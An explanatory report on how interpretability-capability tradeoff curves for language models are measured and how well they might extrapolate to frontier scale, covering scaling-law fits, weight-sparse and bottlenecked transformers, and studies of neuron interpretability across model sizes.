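# How reliably interpretability-capability tradeoff curves extrapolate to frontier-scale models

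## What is an interpretability-capability tradeoff curve, and what does extrapolating one involve?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output, in terms that a person can check. For language models, most of this work looks for structure inside a finished model. A smaller line of work changes the training so that the finished model is easier to read. The readable model usually predicts text less well than an ordinary model that took the same computing power to train. An interpretability-capability tradeoff curve plots a measure of readability against a measure of ability across a set of models that researchers have trained for the comparison.

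The models in these comparisons are small. Extrapolating the curve means fitting a formula to their results and using it to estimate the value for a far larger model. The strongest commercial systems, usually called frontier models, take thousands of times more computation than the largest models compared, so any statement about how much capability a frontier model would lose by being readable rests on this kind of extrapolation.

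### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A language model passes lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using multipliers, called weights, set during training. In an ordinary, or *dense*, model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from thousands of others. Most neurons in these models seem to do many unrelated jobs, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

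One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features overlap. (A feature is a property of the text that the network represents, such as "this is inside a quotation".) For example, a network can fit three features into two neurons by giving each feature its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the others, with the first along the horizontal axis. It signals a feature by setting the two neurons to the coordinates of that feature's direction. If the first feature is on at strength 1, reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and networks routinely clip negative values to zero. The three features can therefore be read without error as long as only one is on at a time. If two are on together, each reads at half strength. Most features are rare, so the network can predict better by representing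 more of them, despite these occasional errors. But the neurons become harder to interpret, because the one on the horizontal axis now takes a nonzero value for all three features and doesn't stand for any single one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) describes the hypothesis as the idea that a dense model approximates a much larger, untangled, sparse one.

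Researchers have tried to undo this by constraining training. One constraint is sparsity, which forces most weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept across many neurons. Another is a concept layer between the body of the network and its output. People label the layer's slots with concepts in advance, and training pushes each slot to switch on when the text contains its concept. The score of every possible next word is then a sum of contributions from the named concepts, plus whatever they failed to capture.

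*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, notes that a strict concept layer can discard information its list of concepts does not cover. Designers often add a side channel to carry that information, which recovers capability but makes the model less transparent. Strong sparsity makes training harder and can limit what the network can express.

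### The frontier, and three numbers that people confuse

For the capability axis, researchers usually use pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), measured in units called nats. Lower is better. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent, taking a geometric average. Pretraining is only the first stage of training, and as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. A tradeoff curve based on loss therefore describes next-token prediction, and it applies to useful abilities only to the extent that loss tracks them.

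For interpretability there is no agreed number. One option is the size of a *circuit*, the subset of a model's parts and connections that suffices for one behaviour. Fewer connections mean less for a person to trace. Here are five invented models of the same design and total size:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Connections in circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1,600 |
| B | 2.2 | 400 |
| C | 2.5 | 100 |
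| D | 2.3 | 600 |
| E | 2.6 | 300 |

B is more capable and easier to interpret than D, and C beats E on both measures, so nobody has a reason to pick D or E. No model in the table beats A, B or C on both measures. Those three form the *capability-interpretability frontier*, the set of models for which no other model of the same family is both more capable and easier to interpret.

The slope of this frontier is the increase in loss for a given gain in readability at one model size. Going from A to B makes the circuit four times smaller and raises the loss by 0.2 nats. Going from B to C makes it four times smaller again and raises the loss by another 0.3 nats.

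The whole frontier can also shift. Suppose the same team trains a model F with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights), and F has a loss of 2.0 with a circuit of 400 connections. F is as capable as A and as readable as B. In their sparse models, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that changing the number of nonzero weights moved a model along the frontier, while raising the total number of parameters improved the frontier itself.

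Unlike the slope and the shift, the *interpretability tax* compares interpretable models with dense ones. It is the extra training compute (or tokens, or loss) that an interpretable model needs to match a dense one. If B took 100 units of compute to reach 2.2 nats and a dense model needs 1 unit, the tax is a factor of 100. If F took 1,000 units to reach 2.0 nats and a dense model needs 4, the tax at that loss is a factor of 250. The tax can grow even as the frontier improves, because dense models improve with scale too. A plot of interpretable models alone therefore can't show whether they are catching up with dense ones.

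### The formulas behind an extrapolation

The standard formula for loss against training compute is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = e + A·C^(−b)

C is compute, measured in multiples of what the smallest training run used. The floor e is the *irreducible loss*, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. People usually interpret it as the part of text that no model could predict. A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and b sets how fast that distance shrinks. In the first row below, b = 0.3, so every tenfold increase in compute halves the distance. Each later row changes the value of one symbol. The numbers are again invented.

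| Curve | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 2.0, A = 1, b = 0.3 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| A raised to 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| b lowered to 0.15 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.50 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
| e raised to 2.2 | 3.20 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.22 |

The first row represents the dense model, and each of the others represents a possible interpretable one. The tax behaves quite differently in each case.

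With a higher A, the interpretable model always needs ten times as much compute as the dense model to reach the same loss. It reaches 3.00 at C = 10 instead of 1, and 2.50 at C = 100 instead of 10. But the difference in loss at equal compute shrinks from 1.00 nats to almost nothing as C grows.

With a lower b, the compute tax grows with scale. Matching the dense model's loss takes ten times its compute at C = 10 and a hundred times its compute at C = 100.

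A higher floor is the worst case, although its constant gap of 0.2 nats looks the mildest in the table. To match the dense model, the interpretable model needs between five and six times the compute at C = 10 and about 200 times at C = 100. At C = 1,000, no amount of compute is enough, because the dense model's loss is below the interpretable model's floor. "A fixed cost" can therefore mean a fixed factor of compute, which a laboratory could budget for, or a fixed number of nats, which extra compute eventually can't make up.

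Between C = 1 and C = 100, the curve with the raised A looks much worse than the one with the raised floor, but at C = 1,000,000 it is the better of the two. Far from the data, the curve's value depends mostly on the floor, which no training run reaches.

Compute alone hides a choice, because a builder can spend the same budget on a big model that sees little text or on a small one that sees a lot. (Compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token.) The two-variable form keeps them apart:

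L(P, D) = e + A_P/P^α + A_D/D^β

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and each term has its own coefficient and exponent. If a model has a floor of 2.0 nats, with 0.4 nats of loss from too few parameters and 0.3 from too few training tokens, its total loss is 2.7. If both exponents are 0.3, ten times as many parameters would lower the total to 2.5, but adding parameters alone could never bring it below 2.3. The formula comes from the 2022 study of the Chinchilla language model, where the fitted floor was 1.69 nats. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to their own ordinary models and got a floor of 1.86.

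Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs also use both formulas for interpretability itself. For a score that should rise with scale, the sign flips and e becomes a ceiling. For one of their scores, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the words that a concept promotes fit the concept's label. A straight line through these ratings would eventually pass 5, the highest possible rating, so the formula has to level off.

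### Direction and level

These fits can be used to forecast the tax's direction (whether it grows or shrinks as models get bigger) or its level (how large it will be at a given model size). Direction is easier to forecast because it only requires comparing two curves, and errors common to both may cancel. Forecasting the level requires every quantity in the formula to be about right. A team could therefore correctly predict that a tax will shrink without knowing whether it will end up at 2 or 200.

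Even whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale depends on the unit. In the raised-A row, the gap is constant in compute but shrinks in nats. Madsen and colleagues forecast a direction when they summarise the effect of their concept layer as a "small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". But the offset they refer to is in the exponents of the fitted curves, and even a slight shift in an exponent makes the gap between two curves widen or narrow with scale in both units.

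### How far the curves have to reach

Interpretable-by-design language models range widely in size. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had difficulty keeping their weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, while Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a concept-layer model, has 8 billion parameters and took 7.6 × 10^22 operations to train. The two designs have little in common, so they do not belong on the same tradeoff curve.

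The most recent frontier figure is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation, puts its training at nearly 10^27 operations. That is about 13,000 times the compute of Steerling-8B, or 4.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, gives about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, which is 3.8 orders of magnitude more than Steerling-8B.

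Some frontier models are closer. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations each, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). For a model just under 10^26 operations, the gap is about 3.1 orders of magnitude. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that because the statement covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest ones could have used more.

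GPT-6 Astra is therefore three to four orders of magnitude of training compute beyond Steerling-8B, the largest interpretable model, and further beyond the small models that supply most of the points on the curves. That is a longer step than the whole range of the fit by Madsen and colleagues, which covered three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which moves the frontier up by 0.7 orders of magnitude annually.

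### What depends on the answer

Extrapolating the curve most directly informs whether a laboratory should try to train an interpretable frontier model. If doing so took only 10 per cent more compute than training a comparable dense model, the case for it would be easy to make. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that weight-sparse models currently need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense models. If that factor held at the frontier, matching GPT-6 Astra would take 10^29 to 10^30 operations. With compute growing fivefold a year, a laboratory would wait roughly three to four years before it could do the run, and by then the compute used for dense models would have grown by the same factor.

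They conclude that training interpretable frontier models from scratch isn't feasible with their method. They would rather build a series of interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for mechanisms that recur in larger systems, or train a sparse counterpart for one narrow part of a frontier model's behaviour, such as deception. A forecast that the tax shrinks quickly would be a reason to spend the money on training interpretable frontier models instead.

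Policy may also come to depend on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. By Kaplan's account, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Under such a rule, a readable design with a small and stable tax could be the quickest way to reach the milestone. If the tax grows with scale, laboratories would have to reach it with tools for reading opaque models instead.

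## What tradeoff curves have been measured so far?

In *Softmax linear units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed a transformer's activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each neuron responds to its input, to boost the most active neurons in a layer relative to the rest. In randomised, blinded tests, people who looked briefly at a neuron could attach a concept to it more often than in an ordinary model. The change reduced capability little or not at all, so the measured interpretability tax was about zero. But the function only damps the weaker neurons, so they can still pass information on. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that lower average activity can mask neurons with several unrelated meanings instead of removing them, a caution that Elhage and colleagues had also raised. A readability score can therefore improve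 because the information that is hard to interpret has moved to parts of the model that the score doesn't measure.

A year later, Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, measured what sparse weights do to capability, without looking at interpretability. They trained image and language models at several sizes and sparsity levels and fitted one formula to the loss:

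L = (a_S·(1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S)·N^(−b_N) + (a_D/D)^(b_D) + c

S is the fraction of weights that are zero, N is the number of nonzero weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because S appears only inside the first bracket, a given sparsity multiplies the parameter term by the same factor at every model size and does not change the data term or the floor c. With N fixed, a sparser model has a lower loss because its nonzero weights can spread over a bigger network, though the gain levels off.

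If this law also held for models sparse enough to read, sparsity would have the same effect as multiplying the parameter count by a fixed factor, rather than adding a fixed number of nats to the loss. But the sparsest models in the fit kept one weight in eight, and models need to be far sparser than that for people to read them.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI plotted capability against interpretability in November 2025. They trained models similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on synthetic Python code. After each training step, they kept the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing the largest, and set the rest to zero. The network started dense, and they lowered this fraction over the first half of training. Each update still applied to every weight, so a zeroed weight could return if the update made it large enough to keep. In the sparsest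 models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end of training.

The researchers measured interpretability with 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, depending on how the string opened. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that still reaches a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The algorithm fixes every part outside the circuit at its average activation, so that those parts carry no information about the input. The interpretability score is the geometric mean, over the 20 tasks, of the number of connections left in the circuit.

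Some of these circuits are small enough to draw in full. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, carries the quote type to the end of the string.

The circuit for counting nested brackets gave a better test of understanding. It averages a bracket signal over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did fail this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

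Circuit size is only a proxy for understanding. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent roughly a researcher-day on each. For the variable-type task, they could follow the algorithm only in outline. They also measured whether a circuit still works when each of its parts can take only two values. Wider models tended to do better on this measure too, but sparser models did worse, even though they had done better on circuit size.

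Gao and colleagues compared one sparse model with one ordinary, dense model that had the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at every task loss they targeted. This result comes from a single pair of models, so it can't show a trend.

### What the frontier plot covers

The trend comes from a separate plot that includes only sparse models. Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, in networks with about ten million to about a billion total parameters. Pretraining losses range from roughly 0.9 to 1.3 nats, and average circuit sizes range from about 500 to 4,000 connections.

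The frontier improves with total size because, when the number of nonzero weights is fixed, a wider network is both easier to trace and more capable. It is easier to trace because each neuron has fewer connections, and more capable because training has more choice about where to put them. This result agrees in direction with the formula of Frantar and colleagues, though it was measured at much higher sparsity.

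OpenAI reads the plot as "suggesting we can build larger models that are both capable and interpretable". That is fair within the range of the plot, but the number of nonzero weights varies only 16-fold, and the range ends just short of the tens of millions at which the team had trouble keeping models interpretable. The networks grew only in width, with the number of layers fixed. Gao and colleagues also drew the frontier without fitting a formula to it, so anyone forecasting results for a larger model must first choose the shape of the curve.

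When Gao and colleagues trained their models on more tokens, the loss fell but the circuits generally grew. At the budgets they tried, extra data moved a model along the frontier without improving the frontier itself. Increasing width shrank the circuits in these experiments, but laboratories that scale up a model normally increase its parameters and data together. Nobody has measured which effect is larger when both grow at the rates typical of frontier training. A forecast based on width alone would probably be too optimistic about readability.

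### Why the hardware penalty stays

The plot also leaves out dense models, so the interpretability tax can't be read from it. Gao and colleagues estimate the tax at a factor of 100 to 1,000, covering both training and running the model. They don't break this range down by model size, so it gives a rough size for the tax but doesn't show whether the tax grows or shrinks as models get larger.

Weight-sparse models are inefficient partly because of the chips they run on. A modern graphics processor does most of its arithmetic in special units that multiply whole, regular blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, roughly 16 times the rate of the rest of the chip, which manages about 60 trillion. The nonzero weights in a weight-sparse model are scattered, so the chip can either multiply full blocks that are mostly zeros or pick out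 the nonzero weights one by one on the slower units. The second option is faster only when fewer than about one weight in a hundred is nonzero.

A chip built for sparse models would help less than one might hope, because the wiring needed to carry any weight from memory to any arithmetic circuit takes up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic. Current chips support a compromise in which the zeros follow a regular pattern, two in every group of four weights, but this keeps half the weights and at most doubles the speed.

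Training a network with a billion parameters and a few million nonzero weights takes about as much compute as training a dense network with a billion parameters. To decide which weights to keep, the procedure computes an update for all of them, including the zeros, and that calculation stays dense however sparse the model becomes. The team had also not managed to fit faster sparse routines into their training code. The gains from width in the frontier plot therefore require as much training compute as a dense network of the same total size.

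Gao and colleagues see room to improve the software and the training method, which currently leaves many neurons dead (permanently inactive). Those improvements could reduce the extra compute these models need. They hold that models with scattered weights will always run less efficiently on chips. This inefficiency doesn't depend on a model being small, so a larger model would have it too.

### The ParityTransformer

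Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, avoid that problem by keeping the weights dense and making the activations sparse. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and holds most of the neurons. Their ParityTransformer inserts a bottleneck before every MLP. In the main version, the bottleneck rewrites the incoming activations as a weighted sum of 48 features selected from more than 30,000.

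A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that similarly learns to rewrite a finished model's activations as a few active, hopefully meaningful, features, but the model may not use those features in its own computation. In a ParityTransformer, the MLP receives only the sum of the selected features, so any feature it uses must be one of them.

Memory has been the obstacle to such designs. Each feature is a direction, a list of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers depending on the size of the model, and loading tens of thousands of these lists at every layer is slow. The ParityTransformer calculates most of the directions on the chip from the feature's index number. Each coordinate of a direction depends on a fixed subset of the index's binary digits. The coordinate is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative otherwise. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate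 that depends on the first and last digits is positive because there are two ones, and a coordinate that depends only on the first digit is negative.

Mack and colleagues prove that any two directions built this way are nearly perpendicular, so features interfere little with each other. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the overlap between two directions is at most about 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.04 in the larger one. To avoid scoring every feature, the bottleneck scores a small top level, keeps the 16 best, and then considers only the features that descend from those.

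To measure the tax, they trained ParityTransformers of two sizes on 20 billion tokens of web text each. They then found how many tokens a dense model of the same size needed to reach about the same loss, and timed both designs on the same hardware. The last column is the token overhead times the time overhead for the main version.

| Parameters | Tokens, dense | Tokens, ParityTransformer | Token overhead | Time per token | Total cost |
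|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million | 2.13 billion | 20 billion | 9.4× | 1.47× | about 14× |
| 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion | 20 billion | 6.7× | 1.22× | about 8× |

Mack and colleagues give a total multiplier of 8 to 14 for the 1.3-billion-parameter scale. Across most of the two ranges, this is at least ten times lower than the estimate for weight-sparse models, although the two teams measured readability differently. A version with a third level of features takes 2.06 times as long per token as a dense model at the small size and 1.55 times as long at the large one. A bottleneck that stores its directions in memory and scores all of them would take 3 to 16 times as long in the cases the researchers could run.

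In the table, the tax appears to fall as the model grows, but it is hard to tell by how much because the two dense models followed different training schedules. Training normally ends with a phase of steadily smaller updates, during which the loss drops noticeably. The large dense model completed this phase, but the small one stopped at 2.13 billion of its planned 10 billion tokens, before the phase had begun, so it probably needed more tokens than a well-planned run would have.

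The large models indicate the size of this effect. A second large dense model, which also stopped early, needed 6.82 billion tokens to come within 1 per cent of the ParityTransformer's loss, more than twice as many as the large dense model that completed its schedule. If completing the schedule had reduced the small dense model's token count by the same factor, the token overhead at the small size would be about 21 instead of 9.4. That correction would make the overhead fall more steeply with size, so the schedules don't explain the fall, but they leave the overhead at the small size uncertain by a factor of about two.

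A more serious problem for the trend is that the two ParityTransformers were trained on different amounts of text per parameter. Both were trained on 20 billion tokens, which is nearly 100 tokens per parameter for the small model and about 15 for the large one. The more text a model has already been trained on, the less it gains from additional text. If the bottleneck reduces a model's capacity, the small model would therefore need more extra tokens to make up for it than the large one. Some of the fall from 9.4 to 6.7 could come from the large model being less thoroughly trained, and two sizes are not enough to separate this from the effect of model size.

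This curve contains little information about how readable the models are. Mack and colleagues ran most of their interpretability tests at only one model size, 1.3 billion parameters, and on a variant trained with extra objectives meant to make its features more distinct. The variant's loss was 2.842 nats, compared with 2.808 for the model used to estimate the tax, so the tax for the variant would be somewhat higher.

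The results of those tests were mixed. In three well-studied circuits, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to the ParityTransformer's features than to those of a sparse autoencoder on a dense model. The ParityTransformer's features did worse on an automatic test of whether a language model can describe what a feature responds to, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder. At the small size, the only interpretability test was whether the features could help find planted documents in the training data. Treating the falling tax as a point on a tradeoff curve requires assuming that the small and large models are equally readable.

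### The Sparse Transformer law

Korznikov and colleagues varied the degree of sparsity much more systematically, in a much smaller model. Their Sparse Transformer has 5 layers and learns from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. In each MLP, only the K most active neurons keep their values, and the rest go to zero. The number of neurons per MLP is 256 times a width multiplier M. They trained every combination of seven widths, from M = 1 to M = 64, with five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit), which makes 35 models. To the final losses they fitted

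L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Both exponents are small. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6 per cent, and cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises it by about 3.2 per cent. To keep the loss constant when the number of active neurons is cut by some factor, width has to grow by that factor raised to the power 0.4, the ratio of the exponents. A model with one-eighth as many active neurons therefore needs about 2.3 times as many neurons in total (8^0.4). Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that very sparse, readable transformers may not have to give up performance.

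That tradeoff compares one sparse model with another, and matching a dense model takes a larger increase in width. Korznikov and colleagues' main model has M = 32 and K = 8, with about one neuron in a thousand active. The dense model with the same loss has M = 4, so the sparse one needed eight times the width. Inactive neurons still take compute, because the network has to calculate every neuron's activation before it can find the eight largest. Sparsity saves compute only when the network calculates the MLP's output. They cite mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, as evidence that extra width can take little compute. Their own model has no such routing, and they don't report a comparison of training compute.

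The formula explains 94 per cent of the variation in loss, but the effect of sparsity is small enough that modest errors matter. For the main model, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.44, and the measured value is 1.466. That error is more than half the predicted effect of going from 64 active neurons to 8. The formula also has no irreducible loss term, so it can't hold for indefinitely wide models. Dead neurons are already a problem at the widest and sparsest corner of the grid (M = 64, K = 8), where they make up nearly 23 per cent of the total. The team therefore chose M = 32 for its main model, in which 3.5 per cent of neurons are dead.

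Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability with an automatic score called AutoInterp. A language model is given the passages that most activate a neuron, writes a description, and then uses only that description to predict which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. Random guessing scores 0.5. They averaged the score over 100 neurons in each model.

| Model | Width multiplier | AutoInterp score |
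|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 1 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 4 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 32 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 32 | 0.866 |

The sparse model is far more readable than any of the dense ones, including the one of equal width, so width alone doesn't explain the difference. The circuits are also small. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, 50 or fewer neurons recovered at least 95 per cent of the probability that the full model gave to its next word, and the median was 12 neurons.

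They also used the model to test why dense networks are hard to read, by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse one with 8,192. Each sparse neuron was represented mostly by about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew mostly on about 150 sparse neurons with unrelated meanings. Superposition predicts this pattern, which suggests that the extra width of a readable model is used to keep those meanings apart.

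AutoInterp covers only four of the 35 models, and only one of those four is sparse. The fitted law describes loss across the whole grid but doesn't measure readability. Using it as a tradeoff curve therefore means treating K as a proxy for interpretability, and nobody has checked how much readability is lost as K rises from 8 to 64 active neurons.

The law also provides little evidence about scale. All 35 models have 5 layers and a hidden size of 256 (the length of the list of activations that passes between layers), and all were trained on 4.9 billion tokens from the same random seed. Width is the only aspect of size that varies. The exchange rate of 2.3 might rise or fall in a deeper model or one trained on more data, and the formula has no term that could capture such a change.

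The table below lists the three sets of measurements. The losses come from different kinds of text, so they can't be compared across rows.

| Source | Scale range | Capability measure | Interpretability measure | Direction of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights, in networks of about ten million to a billion parameters | Loss on Python code | Connections per circuit, over 20 tasks | Frontier improves with width but not with more tokens; no trend measured for the tax |
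| Mack and colleagues | 205 million and 1.3 billion parameters | Loss on web text | Tests of features, mostly at 1.3 billion parameters only | Tax falls from about 14 times to about 8 times |
| Korznikov and colleagues | MLP width varied 64-fold in a 5-layer model | Loss on children's stories | AutoInterp, on four of 35 models | Width offsets the cost of sparsity; no trend measured with depth, hidden size or data |

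## Does the trend with scale depend on how interpretability is measured?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI counted the connections in a circuit, while Korznikov and colleagues scored written descriptions of single neurons. If the two measures change differently with model size, a trend in one may not appear in the other. Models built to be interpretable are too few and too small to show whether this happens. Ordinary models come in a much wider range of sizes, and several teams have measured how interpretable they are.

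### Neurons that recur across models

The widest range of model sizes is in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which covers language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The researchers looked for "Rosetta neurons", which appear in more than one independently trained model. Such a neuron probably tracks something real in the text, because a neuron that mixes unrelated features would probably mix different ones in each model.

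To find these neurons, the team ran two models of similar size on the same text, about 10 million tokens. They computed the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, and kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. Because models split text into tokens differently, they compared activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. There was no minimum correlation, so some pairs could match by chance. But when the team shuffled one model's activations so that the texts no longer lined up, only 20 to 100 pairs remained.

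The number of recurring neurons follows a power law in the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. The fits are very close, although each language curve has only three to six points.

With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones (10^0.6 ≈ 4). Their share of all neurons falls to about 40 per cent of what it was. By the count, the larger model is easier to interpret, and by the share it is harder. Both happen in a control experiment on Pythia, a family of open models that share one training recipe. Here the team matched pairs of models that differed only in their random seed:

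| Parameters | Neurons | Recurring neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

A higher count of interpretable neurons helps someone find the neuron for a particular concept. The share of neurons that are interpretable matters more for ruling out hidden behaviour, because that requires accounting for the whole model.

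The exponent applies to the number of neurons, which grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Across the language models, parameters increase about 300-fold and neurons about 50-fold. A model with ten times the parameters therefore has roughly five times the neurons and 2.6 times the recurring neurons, so the share of neurons that recur falls by about half.

The trend also depends on how long the models have trained. After 1,000 steps, the fitted exponent for Pythia was 1.11, and an exponent above 1 means that the share rises with size. The exponent did not settle near 0.69 until about 25,000 steps, or 50 billion tokens. In the 410-million-parameter model, the number of recurring neurons fell from 9,770 at step 1,000 to 5,178 at the end of training. A team that compared models only early in training could have forecast the wrong direction. The ParityTransformers and the models from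 Korznikov and colleagues all trained on fewer than 50 billion tokens, though nobody has shown that their measures settle at the same stage.

### Why the count and the share diverge

Dravid and colleagues attribute the power law to how a network divides its limited capacity among features. The network has N neurons and more than N features to represent. They assume that some features improve prediction far more than others, and that the importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1.

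Each feature gets an isolation score s, which compares how much of the activity of its best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. At s = 3, the feature contributes three times as much as all the others in that neuron together. The value of isolating a feature is its importance times log(1 + s), so the gains diminish: going from 0 to 1 is worth as much as going from 1 to 3. The scores of all features can add up to at most a fixed multiple of N. The best way to spend this budget is

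s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest.

The cutoff grows as N^(1/β). A feature counts as recurring when its isolation passes a fixed threshold, so the number of recurring neurons grows at the same rate. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

Suppose β is 2, the cutoff is at rank 100 and the threshold is 3. The features ranked 10, 50 and 100 then have isolations of 99, 3 and 0, so 50 features pass the threshold. With about four times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to rank 200. The same three features then have isolations of 399, 15 and 3, and 100 features pass. The number of passing features has doubled and their share has halved, while the features that were already clean have become much cleaner.

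The model doesn't predict the exponent, because that depends on β. It assumes that the supply of features grows at least as fast as the network. If the supply were fixed, a big enough network could have a clean neuron for every feature, and the unreadable remainder would shrink.

It predicts that recurring neurons should become more selective with scale while the rest stay mixed, and the team tested this in language and vision models. For language models, they measured how strongly each neuron's output concentrates on a few words of the vocabulary. Average concentration rose with model size for recurring neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The proportion of yes answers rose with size for recurring neurons and fell for the others.

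An average over randomly chosen neurons can therefore stay flat or fall while part of the network becomes easier to interpret. In the largest Pythia model in the table, a random sample would consist almost entirely of neurons outside that part.

### Human tests on vision models

Before these results, the main evidence on scale came from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They tested nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit (a neuron or similar component) and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The team drew 84 units at random from each model and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which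 76,000 passed quality checks.

Participants scored about 80 per cent on every model, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification test, ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent and did not predict how readable their units were. Participants scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. When participants learned from synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, instead of real photographs, readability seemed to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose.

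The 80 per cent figure also overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two test images came from the extremes of the unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with images from the 99th percentile of activation, and performance dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly but little about how it responds to other images.

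Later work found a flaw in the test. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran it on two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the unit does not respond to. In the original study, participants scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves a gain of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their ranking. The other seven models have not been corrected in this way, so it is unclear whether the trend would still be flat if they were.

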